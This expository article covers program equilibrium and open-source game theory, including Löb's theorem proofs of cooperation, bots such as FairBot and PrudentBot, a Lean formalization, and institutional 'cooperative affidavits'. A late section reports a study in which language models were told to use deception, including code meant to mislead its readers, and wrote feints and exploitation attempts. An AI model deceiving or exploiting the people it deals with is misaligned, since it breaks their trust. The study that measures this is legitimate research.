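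For two DUPOCs, the assurance comes from their code. Let *C* be the statement that DUPOC cooperates with its copy. If *C* has a proof, DUPOC's search finds it and DUPOC cooperates, which makes *C* true. The logician Raymond Smullyan, whom Critch and colleagues cite, told a similar story about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. He used Löb's theorem to argue that the cure must work.

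The proof of the theorem uses three rules about □:

- *Necessitation:* if ⊢ *A*, then ⊢ □*A*. When a proof exists, the system can check it, and so can prove that *A* has a proof.
- *Distribution:* ⊢ □(*A* → *B*) → (□*A* → □*B*). A proof of "if *A*, then *B*" and a proof of *A* together make a proof of *B*.
- *Internal necessitation:* ⊢ □*A* → □□*A*. The system can prove that if *A* has a proof, then the statement "*A* has a proof" has one too.

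It also uses a sentence that refers to itself. Logicians can give every sentence a code number, and Kurt Gödel showed how to write a sentence containing a calculation whose result is that sentence's own number. His method gives a sentence Ψ equivalent to "if this sentence has a proof, the programs cooperate". The system proves each line below.

| Line | In symbols | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
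| 1 | Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → *C*) | Ψ is true exactly if a proof of Ψ would mean that the programs cooperate. | Construction of Ψ |
| 2 | □Ψ → □(□Ψ → *C*) | If Ψ has a proof, so does "if Ψ has a proof, the programs cooperate". | Line 1, necessitation, distribution |
| 3 | □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □*C*) | If Ψ has a proof, and this fact has a proof too, then cooperation has a proof. | Line 2, distribution |
| 4 | □Ψ → □□Ψ | If Ψ has a proof, this fact has a proof too. | Internal necessitation |
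| 5 | □Ψ → □*C* | If Ψ has a proof, cooperation has a proof. | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □*C* → *C* | If cooperation has a proof, the programs cooperate. | The programs' code |
| 7 | □Ψ → *C* | If Ψ has a proof, the programs cooperate. | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | Ψ | Ψ is true. | Lines 1 and 7 |
| 9 | □Ψ | Ψ has a proof. | Line 8, necessitation |
| 10 | *C* | The programs cooperate. | Lines 7 and 9 |

Line 7 is what Ψ means, so deriving it proves Ψ. Lines 1 to 7 are therefore a proof of Ψ, and the existence of such a proof is the only condition for cooperation in line 7. Because Ψ refers to itself, a short proof is enough where we seemed to need an endless series of proofs inside proofs.

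Only line 6 depends on how the programs work. The rest would hold with any other statement in place of *C*.

### Proofs of limited length

Line 6 is not quite right for DUPOC(*k*), because if the shortest proof of cooperation had more than *k* characters, the search would miss it and the program would defect. Let □[*n*]*A* mean that *A* has a proof of at most *n* characters. The code guarantees only □[*k*]*C* → *C*, and Löb's original theorem does not apply to this weaker guarantee.

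Proving the guarantee for one particular *k* is also not enough. A sound system has no proof of a false statement, and it can confirm that there is none of at most a million characters by checking every text up to that length. It can then prove "if this statement has a proof of at most a million characters, it is true", because there is no such proof. If Löb's theorem needed the guarantee for only one limit, the system could then prove the false statement.

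Critch's theorem therefore requires one proof that covers every *k*. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, and let *f*(*k*) be the length limit. If, for some *k*₁,

⊢ for all *k* > *k*₁, □[*f*(*k*)] *p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*),

then there is a threshold *k*₂ such that

⊢ for all *k* > *k*₂, *p*(*k*).

If checking a proof takes a number of characters proportional to the proof's length, the limit *f*(*k*) only has to grow faster than the logarithm of *k*. For two DUPOCs, *p*(*k*) is the statement that DUPOC(*k*) cooperates with its copy, and *f*(*k*) is *k*. One proof can cover every *k* because only that number changes in the code.

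The argument is similar to the previous one, but proof lengths now matter. The sentence Ψ becomes "if this sentence has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*)", where *g*(*k*) is much smaller than *k*. Line 4 needs a longer limit, *h*(*k*), because a proof that checks another proof usually must be longer than the one it checks. Line 5 combines these into a proof of cooperation whose length is roughly *g*(*k*) + *h*(*k*) plus some multiple of log *k*. This length must be less than *k*, or DUPOC would not find the proof and line 6 would not apply.

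At line 9, the proof of Ψ has to fit within *g*(*k*) characters. The general argument has the same length for every *k*, and writing down a particular *k* to apply it takes about log *k* characters, so the proof fits when *k* is large.

Critch's suggested formulas for *g* and *h* would give about 4,500 and 67,000 characters for a *k* of one million if checking a proof took exactly as many characters as the proof. The total is well below a million, but it leaves out the fixed costs, which could be much larger.

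Above the threshold, both DUPOCs find their proofs and cooperate, so Alder and Birch each get 2. Neither can gain by submitting a different program. If Birch switches and Alder's DUPOC still cooperates, Birch's new program must be cooperating too, so Birch still gets 2. If Alder's DUPOC defects, Birch gets at most 0. The two DUPOCs are therefore a program equilibrium. Unlike Tennenholtz's program, DUPOC does not compare texts, so it can also cooperate with some programs that differ from it.

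Once Alder's program has proved that Birch's will cooperate, it could get a payoff of 3 by defecting, but its code doesn't allow that. The program's cooperation benefits Alder because Birch's program can predict it from the code. As Critch points out, the benefit therefore comes from something that happens before the program announces its decision.

### Two CUPODs defect

CUPOD seems the friendlier program. It cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and it never exploits a cooperator, so one might expect two CUPODs to cooperate. The regress argument also suggests that they would, since it implies that neither will find a proof of defection.

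But the proof in the table above also works for defection. Let *D* be the statement that CUPOD(*k*) defects against its copy, and let Ψ be equivalent to "if this sentence has a proof, the programs defect". Line 6 becomes □*D* → *D*, which again follows from the code, because CUPOD defects if it finds a proof of defection. The other steps don't depend on what the statement is about, so line 10 becomes *D*. With length limits added as before, two CUPODs with a large enough *k* both defect and get 0.

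The same argument does not prove that two DUPOCs defect, because nothing in DUPOC's code makes it defect on finding a proof of defection. The statement "if there is a proof that DUPOC defects, it defects" is true, but only because the system is sound, and Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own soundness.

The programs therefore change their behaviour in opposite directions as their searches grow longer.

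| | *k* too small for any proof | *k* above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC against DUPOC** | Both defect and get 0 | Both cooperate and get 2 |
| **CUPOD against CUPOD** | Both cooperate and get 2 | Both defect and get 0 |

Two CUPODs cooperate only as long as their proof searches are too limited to predict each other's choice. If Alder and Birch both used CUPOD, a faster computer could lead both programs to defect, costing each of them $2 million.

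### Cooperation with a given probability

Critch and colleagues also consider a version of DUPOC that acts partly at random. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least *q*. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability *q*. If it finds none, it defects. When this program plays its copy, a proof that each cooperates with probability at least *q* would make that statement true, so the bounded theorem applies again. For large enough *k*, both searches succeed.

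Suppose *q* is 0.9. Each program then defects with probability 0.1, so the probability that at least one defects is at most 0.2. They both cooperate with probability at least 0.8, or 2*q* - 1 in general. If their random choices are independent, they both cooperate with probability *q*², which is 0.81.

With the standard payoffs, each program gets 1.8 on average, since the other's cooperation adds 3 × 0.9 to its payoff and its own cooperation lowers it by 0.9. Birch cannot do better with another program. If its program cooperated with a probability below 0.9, Alder's would find no proof and always defect. If the probability were higher, Birch would give up its instrument more often without receiving Alder's any more often. In any single exchange, however, Alder may ship its instrument and get nothing back, which happens 9% of the time when the random choices are independent.

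Critch and colleagues offer this result as evidence that their findings do not depend on the rigidity of logic. It shows that the programs' actions can be uncertain, but their reasoning is as strict as before, because each program needs a complete proof of a statement about probabilities. The theorem does not cover a party that is 90% confident after inspecting another.

### Payor's lemma

Critch and colleagues concede that Ψ is abstract and hard to relate to the programs themselves. This makes it awkward to apply the argument to people, as they hope to do with their cooperative affidavit. In 2023 Critch published a simpler argument in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, based on a lemma by James Payor. A follow-up post, *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains the lemma in terms of a group of people.

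Let *x* be the statement that everyone in the group cooperates. Call the group *trustworthy* if □*x* → *x*, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it does cooperate. Payor's lemma is:

if ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then ⊢ *x*.

The condition describes a rule of cooperating once the group has verified that it is trustworthy. DUPOC cooperates once it has verified that the other side will cooperate. The proof of the lemma takes six lines.

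| Line | In symbols | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* → (□*x* → *x*) | If everyone cooperates, the group is trustworthy. | Elementary logic |
| 2 | □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*) | If cooperation has a proof, so does trustworthiness. | Line 1, necessitation, distribution |
| 3 | □(□*x* → *x*) → *x* | If trustworthiness has a proof, everyone cooperates. | The group's rule |
| 4 | □*x* → *x* | The group is trustworthy. | Lines 2 and 3 |
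| 5 | □(□*x* → *x*) | Trustworthiness has a proof. | Line 4, necessitation |
| 6 | *x* | Everyone cooperates. | Lines 3 and 5 |

Löb's proof needs Ψ because DUPOC's rule only specifies what happens once cooperation is proved, and gives no way to start the proof. The rule in Payor's lemma requires a proof of trustworthiness, and line 4 derives trustworthiness from the rule itself, so the group's own statement plays the role of Ψ. The lemma also needs fewer assumptions. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* notes that it uses necessitation and distribution but not internal necessitation. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic in the argument for group cooperation, compared with about 18 in one that starts by proving Löb's theorem.

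Critch uses the lemma to prove that three agents will cooperate if each joins in once it has proved that the group is trustworthy. For example, if Alder and Birch brought in a third institute, each institute would check the same statement about all three instead of separately analysing what each partner believes about the others.

A group of determined defectors also counts as "trustworthy" in this sense, because it will never verify that it will cooperate, so □*x* is false and □*x* → *x* is true. But a sound system cannot prove that such a group is trustworthy, because by Löb's theorem it could then also prove that the defectors cooperate. An agent that waits for a proof of trustworthiness is therefore as safe from exploitation as DUPOC.

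Critch's posts state the lemma for proofs of any length, so programs with limited time would need a bounded version. Researchers have also hoped to extend the lemma to uncertain reasoning, where Löb's theorem can fail, according to *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*. In 2026, a wiki entry, *Payor's Lemma*, still described such an extension as only a possibility.

### A machine-checked version

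Critch and colleagues' results apply to any proof system that meets four conditions. It must be able to express every computable function, write the number *k* in about log *k* characters, and use abbreviations within a proof. It must also be able to check a proof of *n* characters with another proof whose length is at most a fixed multiple of *n*.

Duclaux and colleagues replaced these conditions with a specific system, Peano Arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) with two added symbols for cooperating and defecting. An added axiom sets one of these symbols equal to 0 and the other to 1. They measured the length of a proof by the number of symbols in it. For this system, they proved the bounded form of Löb's theorem and that two DUPOCs cooperate.

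The proofs are written in Lean, a language whose core program, the kernel, checks every step. The whole project has about 159,000 lines and covers many other pairings of programs. A reader who trusts the kernel and an existing library of formal logic doesn't have to check the steps by hand. But all the results rest on ten definitions, which a person still has to read because the kernel can't check whether they describe the intended game.

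The new system contains Peano Arithmetic, so it can express every computable function. It writes numbers in binary to keep them short, and it needs no abbreviations. Duclaux and colleagues also weakened the assumption that the length of the checking proof grows at most in proportion to *n*, the length of the original proof. They proved that it grows no faster than *n*¹⁶.

This is enough because the Löb argument checks only proofs whose length is at most some power of log *k*. Raising that length to the sixteenth power still gives a power of log *k*, which is far below *k* when *k* is large enough. But *k* may have to be very large. For a *k* of one million, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, and 20¹⁶ is more than 10²⁰. The sixteenth power of the logarithm does not fall below *k* until *k* exceeds 10³². The bound may be much higher than the work actually required, since Critch expects practical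 proof systems to check proofs in proportion to their length. Still, the theorem alone gives little indication of how large *k* would need to be for two real programs.

### Whether the programs could run

Nobody can work out that size from the existing proofs. Duclaux and colleagues show that a threshold exists but do not compute it. At one point they use a theorem of Gödel's that guarantees a certain proof exists without indicating its length. If Alder and Birch set *k* at a billion, they could not be sure it was enough. If it was too low, they would both keep their instruments and get 0, but neither could be exploited.

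Searching for a proof is a bigger obstacle. The code that Critch and colleagues provide tries texts in alphabetical order, using 100 characters. There are 10⁸⁰ texts of 40 characters. A computer checking a trillion of them every second would need more than 10⁶⁰ years, and each additional character would multiply the time by 100. Duclaux and colleagues, who did not try to run such a search either, proved what the programs would do if it finished.

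The theorem does not depend on the order of the search. Critch and colleagues observe that if each DUPOC tried the proof of their cooperation first, both would finish in a fraction of a second. Alder and Birch could have a mathematician prepare the proof and put it at the start of the search. They would not have to trust the mathematician, because their programs would check the proof and ignore it if it was wrong.

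A prepared proof has to fit the two programs exactly. If Birch rewrites its program, the proof may no longer apply, in which case Alder's program would have to search for a new one. Critch and colleagues suggest that programs could search more efficiently, as existing proof software does, and they conjecture that two DUPOCs could then cooperate on an ordinary home computer. They expect a trade-off between how quickly the programs can verify each other and how much freedom programmers have to write them differently.

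## When the two sides follow different rules

Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, and institutes that write their programs separately will rarely write the same one. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. Rules that depend on what the other program does rather than how it is written can tolerate more differences, but only some pairs of them lead to cooperation.

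### FairBot and PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues' basic program is FairBot, which is DUPOC without a limit on the length of proofs. Two FairBots cooperate even if their texts differ. Let *A* be the statement that Alder's FairBot cooperates, and *B* the statement that Birch's does. The programs' code guarantees □*B* → *A* and □*A* → *B*. A proof of "*A* and *B*" would also prove each half, so both programs would cooperate. Löb's theorem then proves "*A* and *B*".

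The two programs can therefore be in different programming languages, or assign different code numbers to the same formulas. They can even use different proof systems, and will still cooperate if both systems can prove everything that some third system proves, Löb's theorem applies to the third system, and the third system can verify all this. For example, a FairBot that assumes Peano Arithmetic is consistent will cooperate with one that assumes it is inconsistent.

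If Birch submits a program that always ships, FairBot ships too and gets 2, although it could have got 3. *PrudentBot* avoids this by cooperating only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. A program that always ships fails the second condition. FairBot and another PrudentBot meet both, so PrudentBot cooperates with each of them. Like FairBot, it never cooperates with a defector.

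PrudentBot has to check how its opponent would treat a third program, because FairBot and an unconditional cooperator would both cooperate with PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues proved that a program of this kind cannot distinguish the two if it checks only how they treat it. PrudentBot also needs a stronger proof system for the second test. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because no proof of that defector's cooperation exists. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which Peano Arithmetic cannot itself prove, so PrudentBot adds that assumption as an axiom.

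Barasz and colleagues use an example to argue that defecting against a partner that always cooperates isn't mean. Someone has a cold and would rather stay at home than infect other people. The virus could mutate and put the patient in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, whatever the patient does. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would cooperate in return by going out and infecting their friends. If the virus could predict the patient's behaviour and mutate accordingly, the patient would have a reason to bargain with it.

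The example is persuasive partly because nobody cares what happens to a virus. An institute that ships to everyone, by contrast, employs people who would suffer if it lost a $1 million instrument. But Alder cares only about its own payoff, so it does better with PrudentBot than with FairBot in a single exchange that nobody else hears about.

No program, including PrudentBot, could be the best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe a "TrollBot" that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with an unconditional defector. PrudentBot gets 0 against it, while an unconditional cooperator gets 2. Barasz and colleagues don't expect TrollBot to appear in practice, but an institute that refuses to deal with anyone who exploits trusting partners is easier to imagine, and PrudentBot would do badly against that too.

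PrudentBot's behavior is less clear when it can search only proofs of limited length. Duclaux and colleagues studied a version that uses the same limit, *k*, for both tests. Before cooperating with a DUPOC, this version must prove within *k* symbols that DUPOC's own search would find nothing against an unconditional defector. Such a proof may be longer than any that DUPOC's search covers, and whether it fits within *k* symbols depends on an open question about how long consistency proofs have to be. If it fits, the two programs cooperate. Otherwise, they both defect. The same uncertainty applies when two of these PrudentBots meet. Barasz and colleagues expected their results to hold for programs with suitable limits, so a longer limit for the second test might solve the problem.

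### Simulating the other side

It may be impossible to prove much about some programs, such as large neural networks, so Cooper and colleagues favour running them instead. The simplest method would be to run the opponent's program and copy its choice. If both sides did this, each run would start another, and neither program would finish.

Caspar Oesterheld solved this problem in 2019 by adding a small random element. His program cooperates with a small probability *e*. Otherwise it simulates its opponent's program playing against it and copies that program's move (Oesterheld 2022, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*).

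Suppose Alder and Birch both submit this program with *e* = 0.05. Alder's program has a 5% chance of shipping at once. Otherwise it runs Birch's program, which also has a 5% chance of shipping at once and otherwise runs Alder's program again. The chain lasts 20 runs on average, and fewer than 1% of chains last more than 100. The last run ships, and each earlier run copies the choice of the run it started, so Alder's program ships however long the chain is. Birch's program ships for the same reason after a separate chain, and both institutes get 2.

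If Birch submits a program that always keeps, Alder's program ships outright 5% of the time and otherwise copies the defection. Birch gets 3 × 0.05, or 0.15 on average, instead of 2. Alder loses 0.05 on average, so this program offers slightly less protection than FairBot. Raising *e* would shorten the chain but also raise a defector's average payoff, 3*e*. Once *e* is above two thirds, a defector gets more than 2 and the equilibrium fails.

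Oesterheld showed that the simulating program also cooperates with DUPOC. The simulating program either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC, so it cooperates if DUPOC does. If there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, DUPOC will find it and cooperate. The existence of such a proof would therefore ensure that the simulating program cooperates, and Löb's theorem then implies that the proof exists, just as it does for two DUPOCs.

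Both programs also cooperate with CIMCIC ("Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation"), which Critch, Dennis and Russell proposed. CIMCIC cooperates when it proves that, if it cooperates, its opponent will too. It also cooperates with PrudentBot. The program that cooperates only with its own copies defects against all of these programs.

PrudentBot and the simulating program cooperate only if PrudentBot's second test is lenient enough. With *e* = 0.05, the simulating program cooperates with an unconditional defector 5% of the time. If PrudentBot requires proof that its opponent would defect against that defector at least 99% of the time, it rejects the simulating program and gets 0.15 on average. If it requires 95% or less, the two cooperate and PrudentBot gets 2.

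### Simulation with more than two players

Oesterheld's method does not extend easily to three players. A program that simulates two others, each 95% of the time, starts 1.9 new simulations on average, and each of those starts 1.9 more, so the simulations may never end. Cooper and colleagues solved this by having each program first draw a random number of steps. The program then simulates all the programs with fewer steps remaining, giving them a shortened version of its own list of random numbers. The simulations always end because they eventually reach a step at which no program simulates another. Each program in effect simulates a repeated game and responds to what the others did in earlier rounds.

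If all the programs can read the same list of random numbers, they can support any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others could force it down to. This is almost the full range of the commitment folk theorem. The programs have to store and reuse results, because otherwise their average running time is infinite when *e* is small, even though they finish with probability 1.

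Separate lists of random numbers support fewer outcomes, because the players may fail to punish a cheat at the same time. Cooper and colleagues describe three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. Each gets 10 if all cooperate. A lone defector takes 14 and leaves the others nothing, unless they both hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose one pirate's program defects three quarters of the time. Each of the others independently detects this in at most three quarters of cases, so both hire a lawyer at most 9/16 of the time. The cheat then averages at least 10.75, more than the 10 he would get by cooperating. He also averages more than 10 if the others punish him by defecting instead.

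Alder and Birch don't face this difficulty, because each payoff is the sum of the separate effects of their two choices. Cooper and colleagues proved that in such games, separate random numbers are enough for every outcome that independent choices could produce, provided it gives each player strictly more than the worst payoff that can be forced on it.

### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch, Dennis and Russell left open what happens when DUPOC plays against CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, in their proof system, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates whenever the two have the same limit *k*. So if Alder submits DUPOC and Birch submits CUPOD with the same limit, Alder ends up with both instruments.

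If you swap "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DUPOC's code, you get CUPOD. The same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length, because the axioms treat the two actions alike. DUPOC's search therefore succeeds exactly when CUPOD's does, so one program cooperates and the other defects. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

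Both searches fail, even though what each program is trying to prove is true. DUPOC finds no proof within *k* symbols that CUPOD will cooperate, so it defects by default. CUPOD finds no proof within *k* symbols that DUPOC will defect, so it cooperates by default. Increasing *k* for both programs does not help CUPOD, because the result holds for every *k*.

The symmetry depends on how Duclaux and colleagues built the proof system. One axiom sets one action symbol equal to 0 and the other to 1, without fixing which is which. They state this axiom in both orders, so that swapping the actions in a proof never requires an extra step. They also designed the names of programs to swap correctly, and they give every symbol the same length. The argument would not apply to a system that wrote cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, because a proof of exactly *k* symbols might then have a counterpart slightly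 too long for the other program to find. The result therefore settles the question for one reasonable system, but not for every system that Critch, Dennis and Russell allowed.

Duclaux and colleagues also corrected a mistake in the 2022 paper about DIMCID, a program that defects after proving that, if it cooperates, its opponent will defect. For large enough *k*, DIMCID defects against every program, including the unconditional cooperator that Critch, Dennis and Russell said it would cooperate with. Suppose there were a proof that DIMCID defects. Then "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" would also be provable, because its first half would be provably false. DIMCID would find that proof and defect. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, and Löb's theorem shows that such a proof exists.

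It follows that DUPOC and DIMCID both defect when they meet, which answers another open question from the 2022 paper. The match between CUPOD and CIMCIC is still unresolved because it depends on open questions about proof lengths. The mistake about DIMCID is a warning for anyone writing conditional rules. In DIMCID's form, a rule of refusing to cooperate with partners who would take advantage of it amounts to never cooperating, even though it sounds like a reasonable precaution.

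### Which equilibrium a population reaches

Duclaux and colleagues worked out how eight programs play against one another: an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, DUPOC, CUPOD and four others called TitForTatBot, DBot, EBot and OBot. Using the standard payoffs, they then found every equilibrium of the game in which each player chooses one of the eight, possibly at random. The equilibria fall into three groups.

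| Group | Programs in use | Chance that both cooperate | Average payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | DUPOC, alone or with unconditional cooperators, TitForTatBot or both | 1 | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | Unconditional cooperator (1/2), OBot (1/3), EBot (1/6) | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| Full defection | Unconditional defector, alone or with OBot | 0 | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player uses DUPOC at least one ninth of the time. A defector gets 3 from an unconditional cooperator and nothing from DUPOC or TitForTatBot, so defecting would earn more than the equilibrium payoff of 2 if unconditional cooperators made up more than two thirds of the mix. OBot gets 2 from unconditional cooperators and 3 from TitForTatBot, which it exploits. If unconditional cooperators make up exactly two thirds, TitForTatBot can make up at most two ninths without OBot getting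 more than 2, so DUPOC has to make up the remaining ninth.

Duclaux and colleagues simulated a large population of programs to see which equilibrium it might reach. Programs met at random, and those with above-average payoffs became more common. The simulation was run from 1,000 randomly chosen mixtures of the eight programs, and every run reached full cooperation. DUPOC survived in every run, and in 955 of them it coexisted with both unconditional cooperators and TitForTatBot.

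When rare, DUPOC does better than Gauthier's constrained maximisers, who lost ground because they sometimes mistook cheats for honest partners. DUPOC never does this. If DUPOC is a share *s* of a population that otherwise always defects, it averages 2*s* while the defectors get 0, so its share grows, although very slowly at first.

The result is less secure under different assumptions. The outcomes of two pairings, DUPOC against DBot and DUPOC against EBot, depend on the open question about proof lengths. When Duclaux and colleagues assumed the opposite answer, 959 populations reached full cooperation and 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended. In another test, they added two programs that each cooperate with everyone except one target. One of them defects only against DUPOC, which gives defectors an advantage. Full cooperation then emerged in 97.5% of cases.

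In these simulations, a population has time to copy successful programs, but Alder and Birch choose only once. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so they need some reason to expect the cooperative equilibrium instead, such as an agreement the night before.

### Unequal terms and races to commit

Conditional rules can also enforce unequal terms, as the commitment folk theorem implies. Suppose Alder submits a program that ships 40% of the time to any program that is certain to ship, and always keeps against any other. Birch gets 0.2 on average if it accepts these terms by submitting a program that is certain to ship, and at most 0 if it refuses, so accepting is its best reply.

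A program can also impose conditions that benefit nobody. Barasz and colleagues observe that programs can reward or punish any feature of another program's code. Alder's program could refuse to cooperate with any program that lacks a certain pointless line, and Birch would then do best to include it. Barasz and colleagues also say that programs like FairBot and PrudentBot do not solve the coordination or bargaining problem that players face in games with more options than the Prisoner's Dilemma.

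If a demand works only when the other side hasn't yet committed, each side may hurry to make its demand first. Daniel Kokotajlo called this the commitment races problem in 2019. He worried that agents who see an advantage in committing early may commit before they have thought carefully, and that the result could be disastrous. Suppose Alder and Birch each rush to submit the 40% program. Neither program is certain to ship, so neither meets the other's condition, and both institutes get 0. In a game where a clash causes damage, such as two drivers meeting head-on, both could end up much worse off than if neither had committed.

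The Prisoner's Dilemma limits what either side can gain by committing first. Alder gains nothing by committing first to keep its instrument, because Birch will keep its own. Alder can gain by demanding unequal terms, but only if Birch gives in. Birch can discourage such demands by adopting, before it learns what Alder wants, a rule of rejecting unfair terms, as Gauthier's narrowly compliant agents do. But this rule is itself an early commitment. It works well if both sides consider equal shares fair, as they probably would with the standard payoffs. If Alder thinks it deserves more because its instrument cost more to build, the two institutes could end up with nothing even if both are trying to be fair.

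Another answer is for each side to commit to a way of responding instead of a fixed demand. Alder's program could demand better terms but accept equal ones from any program that will take nothing less. When both programs read each other at the same time, neither side can gain an advantage by committing first, and Alder's program avoids a breakdown with a partner that holds out for equal shares. Alder then gains from its demand only against partners who would have accepted less. Each side is still tempted to submit a program that never lowers its demand, since such a program does better whenever the other side is willing to yield.

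### Language models as programmers

Until recently, people wrote the programs that researchers studied in these games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether large language models could read and write such programs. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. In some versions, the researchers removed the comments and disguised the strategies' names, or replaced nearly every name in the code with meaningless text.

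The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when only the strategy names were disguised and 84% of the time when nearly all names were meaningless. Weaker models improved greatly when asked to reason step by step, with one going from 40% to 80% on the original code. All the models were less accurate at predicting programs that act partly at random.

These scores are above the two-thirds accuracy that Alder would need from a partner that reciprocates, but overall scores can hide poor detection of defectors. The task is also easier than the one Alder would face, because how a strategy treats an unconditional cooperator is fixed, whereas Birch's program may respond to Alder's, which may respond to Birch's.

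Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's code and played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma or of a coin-collecting game on a grid. After each match, the models could study the previous code and results and write new programs, for ten matches in all. The researchers told some models only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped, including code designed to mislead its readers.

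The models wrote different programs depending on their instructions. Those with permission to deceive made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to write feints. The cooperative models relied heavily on countermeasures and were the main group to imitate their opponents directly. The deceptive models did not score substantially more than their opponents, but the same model wrote the programs on both sides, so the deceivers had no advantage in skill.

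The dilemma was also not one-shot. Each match had ten rounds, and if a model cheated in one match, its opponent in the next would have read its code. Repetition alone could explain some of the restraint. A closer test of Alder and Birch's position would have each model write one program and play one round, with no second match.

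## The argument for cooperation between institutions that have inspected each other

An organisation has rules, habits and staff, but no source code that determines what it will do. Critch and colleagues nevertheless think two organisations might cooperate in much the same way as two DUPOCs. To bring this about, they propose a *cooperative affidavit*, a document that representatives of both institutions sign after inspecting each other's policies, culture and personnel. The representatives attach the records of what they found.

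### The argument step by step

Critch and colleagues give the argument as four short points after a preamble. With the assumptions in the preamble written out, it runs as follows:

1. Each institution has adopted policies, a culture and personnel that will make it cooperate once it knows that the other will.
2. Each has inspected the other, and the records show that premise 1 is true of both.
3. Members of both institutions can read and understand the records, and this is common knowledge.
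4. In the signed document, both institutions predict that they will cooperate.
5. Members of both can see that the prediction is correct, so each institution knows that the other will cooperate.
6. By premise 1, both cooperate.

Alder and Birch could try this. Alder's board instructs its dispatch manager to release the crate if she concludes that Birch's crate will leave too, and to hold it otherwise. The board also replaces two executives known for sharp dealing. Birch makes the same changes. Two people from each institute then spend a month at the other, reading minutes and interviewing staff. On Friday all four sign the affidavit in one room, and each dispatch manager receives a copy. The crates are due to leave on Monday.

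Alder's manager learns from the records that Birch's manager will release his crate if he concludes that hers will leave. But whether she releases hers depends on what she concludes about his, so her reasoning is circular. She can settle the question using the affidavit, which contains a prediction that both crates will leave. If both managers accept the prediction, each releases a crate and the prediction comes true.

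Premise 5 is the weak point. The prediction is correct only if both managers accept it, and they are supposed to accept it because it is correct. Critch and colleagues acknowledge that this is a kind of circular argument, but they argue that the bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that some such arguments about limited reasoners are valid.

### What holds each institution to its policy

Critch and colleagues stress that the affidavit is not a contract. It is a signed statement of fact that triggers policies the institutions already have, and it adds no means of enforcing them. If Birch's crate never arrives, Alder is left with a false document and no claim against anyone. (In many countries it is a crime to swear a false affidavit. The threat of prosecution would work like a bond, and the argument is supposed to succeed without one.)

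On this account, most of the work is in adopting the policies and producing records good enough to make them common knowledge. This is right, and the difficulty has moved to those steps. On Monday morning, once Alder's manager is convinced that Birch's crate will leave, Alder would still get $3 million by keeping its instrument and $2 million by shipping it. The affidavit doesn't change either payoff, and a more convincing one would only make Alder surer of getting the $3 million if it keeps the instrument. Only the manager's instruction prevents Alder from taking the extra $1 million, and the board can withdraw that instruction by telephone.

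DUPOC has no such problem because its code contains no step at which it could reconsider. An institution needs something else to keep it from reconsidering, such as an outside agent with a visible contract, or managers who would feel too guilty to cheat. If something like this does bind Alder, the affidavit may work. Otherwise, premise 1 is false, and signing a document will not make it true. The affidavit can replace a contract between the two institutions, but each institution still needs something that binds it to its own policy.

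The binding need not be perfect. Suppose each board would overrule its manager one time in five, so neither institute can be more than 80% sure that the other will ship. If 80% is enough under both policies, each institute gets 1.6 on average. If either policy requires 90%, that institute keeps its instrument, the other can foresee this and keeps its own, and both get 0.

One reader of *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* asked why any agent would become the kind that cooperates on such a basis. Alder has a reason to do so before the inspection, because a real policy that Birch can recognise gives Alder 2 instead of 0. A sham policy that passed inspection would give it 3, so the case for a real one depends on how well inspectors can spot a sham.

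### Whether people can follow the circular step

Löb's theorem applies to DUPOC because DUPOC searches for proofs systematically. Critch and colleagues list the abilities other reasoners would need for the theorem to apply to them: representing numbers and computable functions, deriving beliefs from other beliefs, and treating those derivations as objects that take effort to produce. They suggest that these abilities describe general intelligence, and they expect their results to extend to highly general reasoners. People have these abilities to some degree. But no manager checks every possible argument up to a given length, and a manager who reads a valid proof may still not believe it.

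The theorem's usual proof also differs from the affidavit because it depends on the sentence Ψ, which refers to itself and has no obvious counterpart in an office. In their Open Problem 1, Critch and colleagues conjecture that a whole proof could refer to itself instead. Its first line would be "This proof is a proof of *C*", where *C* is the statement that both sides cooperate. *C* would then have a proof, and since a proof of *C* would make *C* true, *C* would follow. The affidavit follows this pattern by citing itself as support. They claim only that such a proof, if it exists, would be suggestive of the argument about institutions.

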